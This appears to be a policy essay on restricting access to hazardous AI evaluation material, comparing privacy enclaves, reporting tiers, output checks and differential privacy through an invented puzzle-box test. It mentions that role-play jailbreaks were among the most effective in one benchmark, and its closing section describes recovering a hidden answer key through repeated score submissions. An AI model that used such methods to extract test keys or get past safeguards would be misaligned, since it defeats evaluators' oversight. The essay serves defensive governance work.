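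| Part | Smallest useful piece | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Four-option questions | None for a person; the whole file for someone training a model | Many readers, no copies |
| Key: letters | None without the questions | Many readers, no copies |
| Short-answer questions | One question that gives away the order of the panels | Few readers |
| Key: short answers | One sentence | Few readers |
| Transcripts | One successful attempt | Few readers until someone has found the successes |
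| Elicitation method | One sentence | Few readers |
| Measurements | A pattern computed from the table | Many readers, no copies, and checks on results |
| Headline finding | All of it | Publish once safeguards work |

The four-option questions stay behind a login even though nobody learns anything new from them. If they became public, other developers might train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the test would no longer measure what a model can work out.

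The headline finding, how much the model helped beginners, is what outsiders most want to know and have the most right to know. The developer could publish the numbers at once if the model had been no help. But it helped a great deal, so publishing them would alert people who want to misuse the model while it will still answer them. Until the safeguards work, the developer can announce that the model has crossed a risk threshold and give the figures to a few outsiders.

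### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers and BioTIER

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, proposed a different way to sort biological tests. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) came out of discussions among experts and has three tiers.

| Tier | Who may have the information | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, scientific domain, general method, participants' background, models tested\*, example tasks\*, method of analysis\*, main findings\*, limitations |
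| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and known researchers | Full threat models\*, detailed methods, detailed results\*, elicitation techniques\* |
| 3 | Only those responsible for dealing with the risk, such as the developer or a national security body | Specific weaknesses of a model\*, training data, private datasets |

An asterisk means the tier can depend on the result. For example, the Forum would normally publish the name of the model tested, but would withhold it if the test had found a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. Models that are already public are an exception, because outside experts may be able to help with a fix. Information about a specific weakness can be shared more widely after the developer has fixed it or after a preset time, such as 12 months.

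This rule is sensible because nobody can know before a test how dangerous its findings will be. But if a developer always publishes reassuring results and then publishes nothing about one model, outsiders can guess why. The Forum suggests that a developer whose model has crossed a threshold might publish only general information, such as the overall level of risk. That is better than silence because the public learns what a competitor or an attacker would have inferred anyway.

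Some experts the Forum consulted wanted more openness when a developer claims that a model *cannot* do something dangerous. Outsiders need to test such a claim, and if it is true there is less to hide. This argument works for results and transcripts, but less well for questions and answers, which can still be dangerous after one model fails on them. An answer key that explains how to open the seventh panel is equally useful to a human reader whether the model scored 90% or zero.

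The Forum's tiers rank the items in the invented package in nearly the reverse of how easily a person could remember them. The table of measurements is a private dataset, so it belongs in Tier 3, while the elicitation method goes into the wider Tier 2. This makes sense if sharing means handing over a copy, because a copied dataset is useful for training a model and nobody can get it back. In an enclave, a hundred people can examine the measurements without taking them away, but each of them would remember the elicitation method. A designer who uses the tiers to decide who may log in will therefore restrict some of the wrong things.

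SecureBio sorts by subject matter. Its BioTIER benchmark has 542 prompts in three sets, according to who should get an answer from a model:

- The 249 prompts in the Catastrophe Avoidance set cover the most dangerous information, and models should refuse them for everyone.
- The 149 prompts in the Biomedical Dual Use Research of Concern set cover research that has legitimate uses but could also do serious harm. Models should refuse the general public and answer verified researchers.
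- The 144 prompts in the Related Biology set are harmless, though some come close to dangerous topics. Models should always answer them.

SecureBio designed the sets to test chatbots, but they also suit a reading room well, since a person who gets an answer from a model learns it just as a reader does. The middle set also addresses the third question, about who could act, by treating verified researchers differently. The top set is a weaker guide to access because its rule is to refuse everyone. That is workable for a chatbot with millions of users, but somebody still has to check an evaluation of the most dangerous subjects. SecureBio gives developers and verified biosecurity researchers access to BioTIER on request.

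A developer could use BioTIER's sets to judge how dangerous a subject is and the Forum's list to check that it has considered every part of the package. The developer would still have to work out how much a reader needs to remember.

### Where to draw the line

Experts who look at the same material often disagree about it. The Forum could not settle how much developers should reveal about elicitation. Many of its experts wanted developers to publish the details so that outsiders could interpret a score. Others feared that the details would help people misuse models. Without a consensus, the Forum left the details in Tier 2. As a compromise, it suggested that a developer publish the number of hours its staff spent on elicitation and the general approach, such as giving the model tools. For the puzzle box, the developer could publish "one day of extra training", which would give a critic some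 idea of the effort without naming the manuals.

At a US National Academies workshop, James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience described the review of a report he had worked on with Microsoft (*Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research*, 2025). They had found that AI tools could redesign proteins enough to get past some of the software that screens DNA orders. Reviewers disagreed widely about what was safe to publish, depending on their own tolerance of risk. The most cautious tended to have the most influence, because information was removed until everyone was satisfied.

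Such a rule also becomes stricter as the group grows. If each reviewer independently has a 10% chance of objecting to a harmless passage, five reviewers will all approve it 59% of the time, but fifteen will all approve it only 21% of the time.

Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, a company that builds AI models of proteins, had a better experience. His company asked outside experts to focus on concrete, immediate risks rather than imagined ones, and they agreed with one another fairly easily. He thought the instruction might explain why. It may well, but reviewers told to ignore speculative dangers can still be wrong when they agree. Diggans pointed out that there is often no way to find out, since nobody is going to make the worrying proteins to see whether they work as weapons.

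Too much caution also has drawbacks. EvolutionaryScale removed millions of viral sequences from the training data of one model, and Sofroniew acknowledged that this made the model less useful to people developing vaccines. If the rules for an evaluation are too cautious, fewer outsiders can discover that a reassuring result is wrong.

Writing such judgements down in a fixed form can make them more consistent. Atanda and colleagues developed a process for doing this at the Meselson Center, which works on biological threats within the research organisation RAND, to decide what the centre should publish. Before a project starts, its leader describes any hazardous information the project might produce, the harm that information could do and who might exploit it, along with the benefits. This usually takes under half an hour. Within eight weeks of the start, and no later than the project's midpoint,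 the team fills in a longer form on how new and accessible the information is, and scores likelihood and consequences from 1 to 5. The team repeats both forms at the end, before publication, to catch hazards that nobody foresaw.

The average scores place the project on a five-by-five grid, which leads to one of four recommendations: carrying on as normal, publishing without the hazardous methods or data, sharing the results only with people who need them, or not doing the research. A study that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences would get the second recommendation. Managers make the final decision, and in hard cases they can call on a review board of internal and external experts.

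The written reasons may be more useful than the grid. Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that the grid works worst for unlikely but severe events, because it can put probabilities of 0.01% and 1% in the same box. In the earlier calculation for forty readers, those two rates gave a 4% and a 98% chance of a leak. For such cases they recommend calculating the expected harm directly. One expert they consulted also warned that it is very hard to control where information goes once the government has it, even if officials are supposed to share it only with those who need it.

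### Sorting without creating more readers

The people who judge the material have to look at it, and they will remember it as well as anyone else. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote the BioTIER prompts, which then went through three rounds of approval. If fifteen people each read all of the developer's package to sort it, the chance of a leak over the next ten years would be about 14% at the illustrative rate of 0.1% per person per year, not counting any outside reviewers.

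The people who wrote each part are the obvious ones to ask first, since they already know it. They can answer the four questions in writing without quoting the content. For example, they might write, "The item is one sentence, two experts have checked it, it works on every box of this design, and a day's search did not find it." A manager can tell from this that few people should read the item, without learning how to open the box. RAND's first form works similarly, in that managers begin with the project leader's description.

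The authors also have interests that could bias their labels. A developer might call a badly written question hazardous to keep critics away from it, or call a dangerous one harmless because it wants to publish. An independent sorter can check the labels on a random sample. If the authors had mislabelled 20 of the 100 short answers, someone who read ten of them would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one mistake. She would leave with at most ten of the answers in her head.

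Sampling does not work for the transcripts, because the danger may lie in one conversation out of 5,000. A sorter who read 500 of them would have only a 10% chance of coming across it, and reading them all at 250 words a minute would take 42 eight-hour days. Setting aside every attempt that the graders marked as successful would require no further reading, but it could miss the dangerous one. Graders work from the answer key, and the people who wrote the key did not know of the model's way round the seventh panel, so the graders may have marked that attempt as a failure. The whole set therefore has to stay with a few readers until someone finds a better way to search it.

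## Controls on the data and the workplace

An enclave's operators alter the data before anyone sees it and control the place where people work on it. Both kinds of control assume that harm comes from identifying someone or taking a file away. Some of these controls need replacing when a reader can do harm with what she has understood. For example, the same login would protect the developer's two million measurements far better than its one-page elicitation method, which a reader could learn and use without taking the file.

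### Taking the danger out of a question

Removing identifiers works for personal records because an economist's research doesn't depend on anyone's name. A hazardous question seldom has a part that staff can delete without changing what it tests. For example, "The sixth panel has moved and the seventh will not. What should I try?" no longer tests the same thing if staff remove the order of the panels. Deleting names helps here only by hiding the experts who wrote the questions from anyone who might want to approach them.

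One substitute is redaction. A critic might read "One panel has moved and the next will not" with the numbers blacked out. She can still check how many attempts the model had and whether two graders agreed. But she cannot tell whether the marking guide gives a wrong answer, which is the sort of mistake an outside expert is there to find. A developer can also black out whatever embarrasses it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore proposes that auditors review the unredacted material and attest that the redactions are reasonable. This would expose a dishonest redaction, but it would also increase the number of people who see the hazardous material.

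The holder can instead describe the question in general terms: "The model has to work out why a sliding part has stuck, given two earlier steps." From this, an expert can judge whether the skill matters to someone who wants to open a box. But she has to trust that the question is a good one, and she cannot test a model with only a description.

A stand-in item, a harmless question written to test the same skill, does give the model something to answer. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), short for "weapons of mass destruction proxy", is the best-known collection. It has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. The questions are meant to test knowledge that is a precursor, a neighbour or a component of something hazardous. For the puzzle box, a precursor might be how sliding panels lock, and a neighbour might be a similar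 box whose solution is printed on the packaging. A component might be how a pin drops when something tilts, which nearly reveals the solution. To avoid revealing hazardous knowledge in this way, the benchmark's team excluded every question that an expert flagged as sensitive, and had two more experts check each question in biology and chemistry.

A low score on such a set is more informative than a high one. A model that lacks the surrounding knowledge probably lacks the hazardous knowledge too, but a model that has it may still be unable to combine the steps. Accuracy on the public questions was similar to accuracy on 122 questions that the team had withheld. This is encouraging, but with 122 questions a score near 50% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The comparison is also weak evidence about a model whose developer has trained it to do badly on the public set.

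*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, found that models could often guess the answers to the benchmark's multiple-choice biology questions when shown only the four options. The researchers dropped every question that three other models could guess this way, which left 868.

A holder can measure how well a stand-in predicts the real task. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) suggests placing tasks on a common scale of similarity and accepting a stand-in only if it predicts performance on similar tasks, for example with an R² above 0.25 on fresh data. This is a low bar. R² is the share of the variation in one score that another score accounts for, so at 0.25 three quarters of the variation is unexplained, and the typical prediction error is only about 13% smaller than from guessing the average every time. The tasks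 in the check are also harmless, so applying the result to the dangerous task is still an extrapolation. A developer that holds both the stand-in and the hazardous tasks can do better by running a dozen models on each set and publishing how closely the scores agree. Outsiders can use that figure without reading the hazardous questions.

Stand-ins for physical work leave out even more. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices tried to produce a harmless virus that made cells glow green. The organisers provided an equipped laboratory, left out the work of acquiring materials and divided the project into separate tasks, some of them simplified. They warn that the results cannot show whether a participant could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project alone. Although the virus was harmless, they asked an advisory board that included national security experts to approve publication.

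### Synthetic prompts for a nuclear classifier

In 2025 Anthropic described a case in which stand-ins were the only practical option because both sides had information to protect. It wanted a classifier, an AI system that labels content, to flag conversations with its Claude models that might be about building nuclear weapons. The people at the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) who knew what to look for could not share classified information, and Anthropic had to protect its users' data.

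NNSA staff first spent a year probing Claude for dangerous answers in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, written at a classification level Anthropic's staff were allowed to see, and Anthropic used the list to build the classifier. To test it, Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of synthetic ones (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*), some concerning and some benign. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the scores against the expected labels. Both then refined the classifier and repeated the cycle.

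The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly, which means about 73% of the prompts were harmful. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were benign, and with a sample that small the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4%. In real use, most conversations that mention nuclear weapons are likely to be innocent, so even a 1% rate would produce many false alarms.

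Some false positives did appear once the classifier was running on real traffic. It flagged conversations about news events in the Middle East, which Anthropic cleared with a second tool that reviews several flagged conversations together. The company concedes that real conversations often fall into grey areas that synthetic data rarely captures. It also reports that the classifier caught the company's own testers, who did not know it was running. That is a useful check, but the testers were deliberately writing concerning prompts, which are the easy cases to catch.

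This arrangement has two features worth copying. The people who judged the labels already knew the secrets, so the test didn't reveal them to anyone new. The indicators also let Anthropic's staff build a useful classifier without learning why each item was on the list. But nobody at Anthropic can tell whether NNSA left out an important indicator because it was too secret to share. The method also suits a classifier better than a capability test, since a classifier only has to recognise a dangerous request, while a capability test has to measure whether the model can answer one.

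### Locked rooms

Operators of physical enclaves try hard to stop anyone from carrying data out. LIDA's *Safe Rooms* describes rooms at the University of Leeds where visitors leave phones, laptops and bags in lockers, and the rules on recording devices also cover pens and pencils. Staff record who uses each room and when. ADR UK's *Secure data access opportunity from the SafePod Network* describes desks with CCTV and screen barriers. Five Safes' *Safe Settings* describes machines that have no outside connection and don't let users download anything. In the United States, the Census Bureau's *Secure Research Facilities* describes centres where staff log and monitor everything a user does. Under the Bureau's *FSRDC Disclosure Avoidance Review Procedures* (2024), even a researcher's notes need approval before they leave the centre.

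*Rules for researchers*, from the British enclave UK LLC, requires an official request even for "a single number that you could easily remember or write down". This rule is sensible for statistical data because it reminds honest researchers that a remembered figure is still an output, but a camera cannot show whether someone is obeying it.

Examinations provide better evidence about memory than enclaves do, because candidates have a reason to remember the questions. In 1994 the test-preparation company Kaplan sent employees to sit the computerised Graduate Record Examination (GRE), used for admission to American graduate schools. Each sat the test once and was told to remember whatever they could. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994), 20 employees collected 70% to 80% of the questions within a few weeks. Kaplan's director for the GRE said the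 company could have been more efficient by assigning each person ten questions. The test's owner suspended it for a few days and arranged for a smaller share of candidates to see each question. Viadero (1998), who puts the number of test-takers at 22, reports that Kaplan later paid $150,000 and agreed not to memorise and reproduce the questions again.

A leak from memory can go unnoticed for much longer when nobody announces it. The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), which certifies specialists, penalised 139 doctors for sharing or seeking its examination questions. A preparation course had encouraged doctors to relay questions from memory straight after the examination, although each had signed a pledge not to disclose them (ABIM, 2010). The board's staff found out when they saw the questions on the course's website (*Physicians sanctioned in board exam cheating scandal*, 2010).

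These cases overstate the risk from a small group of reviewers, since most reviewers have no buyer for what they remember. But they show that ordinary people can together reconstruct a large part of a test, even when nobody can take a copy. The board could remove hundreds of compromised questions from its examination, but a developer cannot withdraw the fact that a pin drops when the box tilts to the left.

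### What each workplace control still does

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) lists further technical controls for dangerous biological data, including watermarks (hidden marks that identify a copy) and decoys (fake records that an honest user has no reason to open). The table combines the paper's main controls with the usual controls of an enclave.

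| Control | For personal records | For hazardous content | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked downloads | Keep the records inside | Keep long files inside but cannot hold back a memorable sentence | Keep |
| Isolated machines | Keep out hackers | Keep out hackers, who would otherwise become unknown readers | Keep and strengthen |
| Supervised rooms | Prevent photographs and copied notes | Limit a reader to what she can memorise | Keep |
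| Session logs | Can reveal a search for an individual | Show who opened which page, but not what she remembered | Keep for longer |
| Rate limits | Slow down bulk copying | Slow down bulk copying but do nothing for a short text | Keep for large files |
| Watermarks | Help trace a leaked file | Help trace a leaked file, unless someone retells it in her own words | Keep for files |
| Decoys | Expose someone browsing where she shouldn't | Expose intruders but seldom an invited reader, who is supposed to read everything | Change |

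Isolation matters more for hazardous content than for personal data. A hacker who copies the marking guide gives it an unknown number of new readers, whom the holder cannot warn or question. An isolated machine does not affect what approved readers remember, but it stops the number of readers from growing without the holder's knowledge.

A rate limit protects long material better than short material. A limit of 120 transcripts a day, about as many as a person can read in eight hours, would hardly bother an honest reviewer, but someone trying to copy all 5,000 would need about six weeks and would probably attract attention. The elicitation method takes two minutes to read, so any limit that lets a reader see it lets her read all of it.

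Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in these tools. Editing may destroy watermarks in biological data, and somebody could plant one to incriminate an innocent user. Software that looks for unusual behaviour, such as a surge of downloads the week before someone leaves a job, needs a good record of normal behaviour or it will raise false alarms. Recognising people by how they type takes months of data on each user, which few visiting reviewers would supply.

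One kind of decoy can sometimes trace a leak even when a reviewer repeats the material from memory. The developer could put a different false detail in each reviewer's marking guide, and if one of those details turned up outside, the developer would know whose copy it came from. But a good reviewer, whose job is to find mistakes, would report the false detail as a defect. The leak would also have to appear somewhere the developer was looking, and a reviewer who explains a method to a friend doesn't publish anything.

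Logs are more useful, provided the holder keeps them. The holder cannot detect a leak from them, but once one is discovered, can use them to narrow down who could have caused it and what else those people know. An ordinary enclave's session log loses most of its value when the project closes, but for hazardous content the holder should keep the list of who read what for as long as the content is dangerous.

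Some proposals for AI evaluations already borrow these controls. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests that outside evaluators examine a developer's safeguards in a monitored environment, with time limits, an audit trail and no more access than they need. This should work well for the weights of a safety classifier, the millions of numbers that determine how it behaves. It works less well for the threshold at which the classifier blocks a request, because an evaluator can easily remember a single number. But the developer can change the threshold after the visit, which makes the old value much less useful.

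### Deletion and withdrawal of access

Every enclave has a way to end access. Under *Conditions of use and Access the Safe Center Room b105* (2026), from the Portuguese business school NOVA SBE, the security department removes access to the room from a user's identity card when the approved period expires. If researchers hold their own copies of the data, the rules usually also require them to destroy those copies.

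Destroying the files when access ends is a strong control for personal records, because most of the risk ends with the access. It does very little for a marking guide with hazardous content, because people who have read the guide still know what it says, even if a certificate of destruction accurately records that the file is gone.

Withdrawing access early is still worthwhile. A thief cannot use a closed account, and a reader who cannot return to the text will forget the details. The developer should close access to each part as soon as a reader has finished with it, rather than at the end of the project. It should also plan for later questions. ONS can reopen a closed project for the economist. For hazardous content, it is safer to send a follow-up question to someone who has already read the material than to recruit a new reader.

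### Biosecurity Data Levels

Bloomfield and colleagues have more confidence in enclaves, and they are largely right for newly created data about pathogens, for which they propose five Biosecurity Data Levels. The levels are one attempt to put into practice a general call for such controls, which more than 100 researchers had already endorsed after the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference on genetic engineering.

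| Level | Data | Access | Added controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open | Optional monitoring |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed | Logs, rate limits |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | Accredited users | Hardware keys, watermarks |
| 3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect people, such as how easily they spread | Approval of each use | Enclave, more sophisticated decoys |
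| 4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses with enhanced traits | Advance screening | Enclave, facial recognition |

Bloomfield and colleagues write that enclave practices, organised under the Five Safes, "map cleanly" onto the governance of hazardous biological data. This is plausible because the danger comes from large collections of data. A person can learn very little from one laboratory measurement, but many measurements together can be used to train a model to predict what a virus will do. The paper cites some evidence that training on this data affects what models can do. Developers left viral proteins out of the training data of ESM3, a protein model, and it did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses. Evo 2, which models genomes, was also weak on human viruses after a similar exclusion, and improved when researchers trained it further on the kind of data that had been left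 out.

If only a model can exploit the data, restricting access to the file contains most of the hazard. The dataset is too large for a visitor to memorise, so blocked downloads, isolated machines and rate limits protect it just as they protect census records.

The proposal still has limits. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) proposes restricting only a narrow set of data, with regular reassessment. Older data is already public, and Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out that nobody can recall it and that other people can use it to give a model an ability its developer left out. The levels are also based on the assumption that a model needs laboratory measurements of what viruses do, but several existing models predict how well a virus will do from its genetic sequence alone. If models can learn the dangerous patterns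 from data at a lower level, an enclave around the higher levels will protect less than its designers hoped.

### When a trained model leaves the enclave

Privacy controls apply least clearly to hazardous knowledge when a researcher wants to take home a model she trained inside the enclave. Suppose she trains one on the developer's two million measurements of the puzzle box. She could not memorise the table, but the model file would let her predict how any panel will move at any force and angle, and it might fit on a memory stick.

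Privacy enclaves have struggled with trained models for some years. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) explains that enclaves designed their checks for tables and graphs, which a person can read. A person can't read a model file in the same way, and the file may contain traces of the records used to train the model. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) presents software that runs simulated attacks on a trained model to find out how much it reveals about its training data. Its developers want enclaves to release models safely, because other scientists cannot reproduce a result if the model has to stay in the enclave.

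The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has a stricter rule for human genetic data. *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) classifies a generative model trained on controlled data as a derivative of that data. Researchers may share the model only with collaborators whom NIH has also approved, and may not keep it after the project closes. NIH describes this as a temporary pause while it works out how researchers could share such models safely.

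Privacy tests measure whether an attacker could recover an individual record or tell that it was in the training data. They are the wrong tests for hazardous data, because the general pattern a model learns is itself the hazard. A model of the puzzle box could pass perfectly, with no trace of any single measurement, and its owner could still use it to learn how to open the seventh panel. The tests suit medical research, where the ideal model captures the general pattern and retains nothing about individual patients.

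Bloomfield and colleagues want enclaves to guard against the extraction of training data and to bar the export of raw weights from models trained on high-hazard content. The export ban is more important. Safeguards inside the model are unlikely to replace it because, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* explains, biological foundation models cannot recognize a user's intent or refuse a request.

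If researchers can't export a model, they have to use it where they trained it, so the enclave needs enough computing power for both jobs. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that existing enclaves have not hosted AI training on a large scale, and they want the US Congress to help pay for enclaves that can. Knowledge can still leave the enclave despite the export ban, since anyone allowed to query the model inside can ask it for the best angle and remember the answer.

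### Controls for the invented package

The developer can put the measurements in an ordinary enclave with blocked downloads and a rate limit, and require that any model trained on them stay in the enclave. The same controls suit the 200 four-option questions, and decoys work unusually well for those questions. The developer can add a few questions with arbitrary wrong answers. If a later model reliably gives those answers, its training data probably included the file.

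For the 100 short-answer questions, the developer can write stand-ins about a harmless box and show them to anyone who wants to judge the test's style and difficulty. A few readers see the originals, and the developer publishes how a dozen models scored on both sets. The developer can also run the same model on the harmless box and release those transcripts in full. Critics could then see whether the testers prompted the model clumsily, but they would learn nothing about the unexpected way round the seventh panel.

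To judge whether the testers could have got more out of the model, a reviewer must see the actual elicitation method. The developer should show the page describing it to very few people, on an isolated machine. When they have finished, the developer should close their accounts and keep a list of who read the page.

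## Checking what is allowed to leave

A reviewer who has studied the puzzle-box material will want to take something out, even if it is only a score or her opinion of the test. In an ordinary enclave, she would submit it to output checkers like those who clear the economist's results. Most of their rules do nothing to contain hazardous knowledge, but the rule against releasing results that can be subtracted from one another also protects an answer key.

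### Rules for tables

When a total covers very few contributors, one of them may be able to work out another's figure. *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control for Outputs* (Griffiths, Greci and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an industry with two companies and a published turnover of £1 million. Company A knows that its own turnover is £400,000, so its rival's must be £600,000. If the total covers three companies, A can only work out the combined turnover of the other two. Three is therefore the lowest minimum number of contributors with a clear statistical justification, and data owners set minimums from three to 30. Most now choose five or ten to leave a margin for error and to make subtraction harder, according to *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking* (Ritchie, 2023).

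Statistics Netherlands' *Guidelines for microdata environment output* (2026) set these limits:

- At least ten people or organisations must stand behind every cell in a table. Researchers blank out smaller counts, including most zeros.
- In tables about organisations such as companies or hospitals, the largest contributor may supply at most 50% of a cell's total.
- In a table of counts, no cell may hold more than 90% of its row or column, because anyone could then infer something about nearly everybody in that group.
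- A statistical model needs at least ten degrees of freedom, which roughly means ten more observations than quantities to estimate.
- Maximum and minimum values normally stay inside, since each usually describes one person or firm.

The manual illustrates the 50% limit with a table of company investment. One cell totals €389 million from 23 companies, so it meets the minimum of ten. But one company invested €234 million of that, or 60%, so the researcher may not export the figure.

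Two tables that each meet the limits can still reveal someone's information when combined. In one of Ritchie's examples, a researcher reports that the 16 residents of a village earn £49,125 on average, then leaves out the highest earner as untypical and reports an average of £32,400 for the other 15. Multiplying each average by the number of people gives totals of £786,000 and £486,000, so the missing resident earned £300,000. Age bands can cause the same problem. If one table groups children as 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, and another as 0 to 5 and 6 to 10, anyone can work out the figures for five-year-olds. The Government Analysis Function's *An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* (2026) recommends using the same categories every time. It also advises agencies to blank out other cells whenever they blank out one, so that nobody can work out the hidden value from the row and column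 totals.

Fixed limits block some safe results and allow some unsafe ones, so many enclaves let trained checkers depart from them. Griffiths and colleagues note that a count of two or three cases of a cancer across the whole UK is often safe to release. Alves and Ritchie, in *Runners, repeaters, strangers and aliens*, give the opposite case, an invented table in which all 20 men with diabetes are overweight. A count of 20 can pass a fixed limit, but anyone who knows that a man in the data has diabetes can infer from the table that he is overweight.

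At Statistics Netherlands, two checkers review each output and aim to finish within an hour. They are generally unfamiliar with the project's content, and they leave it to the researcher to compare the output with earlier ones. This arrangement assumes that researchers are honest. Ritchie says output checking does not try to catch someone who falsifies results to smuggle information out, because checkers probably could not detect it and vetting should already have excluded that person.

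### Differential privacy

Checkers can never be sure that they have ruled out subtraction, because they don't know which tables will appear next year. Differential privacy deals with this by adding random noise to every result, enough to hide whether any one person is in the data. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, defines it by comparing two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except that one contains an extra person. A randomised program *K* meets the definition if, for every set *S* of possible results,

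Pr[*K*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*K*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. When ε is 0.1, exp(ε) is about 1.105, so one person's presence or absence can make any result at most 10.5% more likely. This holds whatever else an attacker knows, including every other table ever published. However, the ε values of successive results add up, and Dwork warns that overly accurate answers to too many questions will destroy privacy. NIST, the US standards agency, calls the method relatively mature and names the Census Bureau among its users.

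Dwork also explains that the definition does not cover harm from the findings a study is meant to produce. In one example, a study finds that smoking causes cancer, and a smoker called Mary has to pay more for insurance as a result. Differential privacy does not count this as a breach, because she would have paid more even if she had not taken part.

### Why a dangerous sentence passes

The instruction "Tilt the box to the left until a pin drops" contains no information about any person. It has no cell count or largest contributor, so a checker applying the Dutch limits would have no reason to stop it.

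An average over thousands of transcripts can be just as revealing. Suppose that a reviewer sorts the developer's 5,000 transcripts by what the model suggested first, and asks to export this table:

| First suggestion | Transcripts | Average mark out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Press a panel | 2,300 | 0.2 |
| Pull a panel | 2,300 | 0.2 |
| Tilt the box | 400 | 3.1 |

The smallest group has 400 transcripts, and no single transcript can supply even 1% of its marks. Differential privacy would not help either, because it adds noise to hide individual transcripts while preserving the general pattern, and here the general pattern reveals the method. One transcript can shift the average for tilting by only about 0.025 marks, so at an ε of 0.1 the noise would typically be about 0.25 marks, and anyone could still see that tilting works.

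Privacy rules would also block harmless outputs. Statistics Netherlands does not allow figures about a single institution, even if the institution is anonymous. If an enclave treated each AI model as an institution, it could not release an individual model's score, even if that was the result people wanted.

Enclaves also have little experience of checking text, which makes up most of an evaluation. *What are the output disclosure control issues associated with qualitative data?* (Green, Ritchie and colleagues) points out that the same rules work for all quantitative data because it can ultimately be seen as tables of numbers, while interviews, court records and videos may each need a different solution. A later guide for enclave managers, *Setting up output checking processes* (Green, Kendal and colleagues, 2024), still found relatively few guidelines for such material and no obvious best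 practice. According to *Qualitative Data*, a page of advice for output checkers, software can remove names and places from text but cannot yet handle clues in the context, such as those in the sentence about the pin, which contains no names or places.

### Reviewing meaning

Somebody therefore has to read the output and judge what it would enable a person to do. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) describe such a review. They tested how well eight models resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Because nobody can take back a published result, they treated every release as irreversible and judged it by the worst harm that could realistically follow. They considered how severe and widespread the harm would be and whether anyone could reverse it. They also considered whether the content had a lawful use, how capable the likely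 attackers were, and whether those attackers were short of information or of materials.

The team published an overall grade for each model but withheld each model's results for particular hazards. For weapons that kill indiscriminately, it doesn't expect ever to publish anything more detailed than an average across all the models. Averaging is a sensible protection there because the danger is in knowing which model to use. But averaging doesn't hide which methods work, and the published averages show that role-play prompts were among the most effective. The team therefore named only broad categories of attack and withheld the specific ones.

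Experts sometimes favour publication. Specialists in child safety told Maple and colleagues that each model's results on child sexual exploitation would help the organisations that respond to it. The team expects to publish these results once it can give proper margins of error. A checker who knew only that the subject was sensitive would probably have withheld them permanently.

Enclaves and hazard reviewers have different defaults. Ritchie advises enclaves to release an output unless they can describe a plausible chain of events that leads to a breach, since a checker who keeps asking "what if?" will always find another objection. Checkers of hazardous content should also have to describe such a chain, but if they cannot agree on whether the chain is plausible, they should hold the output and set a date to reconsider it, as with material that is hard to sort.

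The main drawback of reviewing outputs for meaning is that the checkers have to read the hazardous material. OpenSAFELY's *Permitted Outputs Policy* requires two trained people to review every output independently. According to the Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025), these checkers see the researcher's results but not the patients' records, and most checks take under half an hour. It is hard to keep hazardous material from checkers in the same way, because someone who has never seen the marking guide cannot tell that "tilt" is the dangerous word in a critic's report.

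At the illustrative leak rate of 0.1% per reader per year, two new checkers would have a 2% chance of leaking the material over ten years, and a rota of twelve would have an 11% chance. The developer should instead appoint checkers from among the existing readers and make sure nobody checks their own output. Software can help by searching each output for phrases from the answer key, which adds no readers but will miss paraphrases.

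Some of the technical rules are still useful. Statistics Netherlands bans hidden columns and zipped folders, and staff should keep such bans because a spreadsheet could conceal part of the table of measurements.

### Repeated scores and the answer key

An attacker can use subtraction to recover an answer key as well as a villager's salary. Suppose that outsiders can read the 200 four-option questions, submit a set of answers and learn how many were right, but never see the key. One of them submits her model's answers and scores 141. She changes her answer to the first question from B to C and submits the whole set again:

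1. If the score falls to 140, B was right.
2. If it rises to 142, C is right.
3. If it stays at 141, both are wrong. She tries A, and if the score rises to 142, A is right. If it doesn't, the answer is D.

She needs at most two further submissions for each question, or 401 for the whole key including the original one. She needs fewer if the model is good, because one change is enough to confirm an answer that was already right. If the model starts with 141 correct answers, and the correct answers to the other 59 questions are spread evenly over the remaining options, she would need about 240 submissions.

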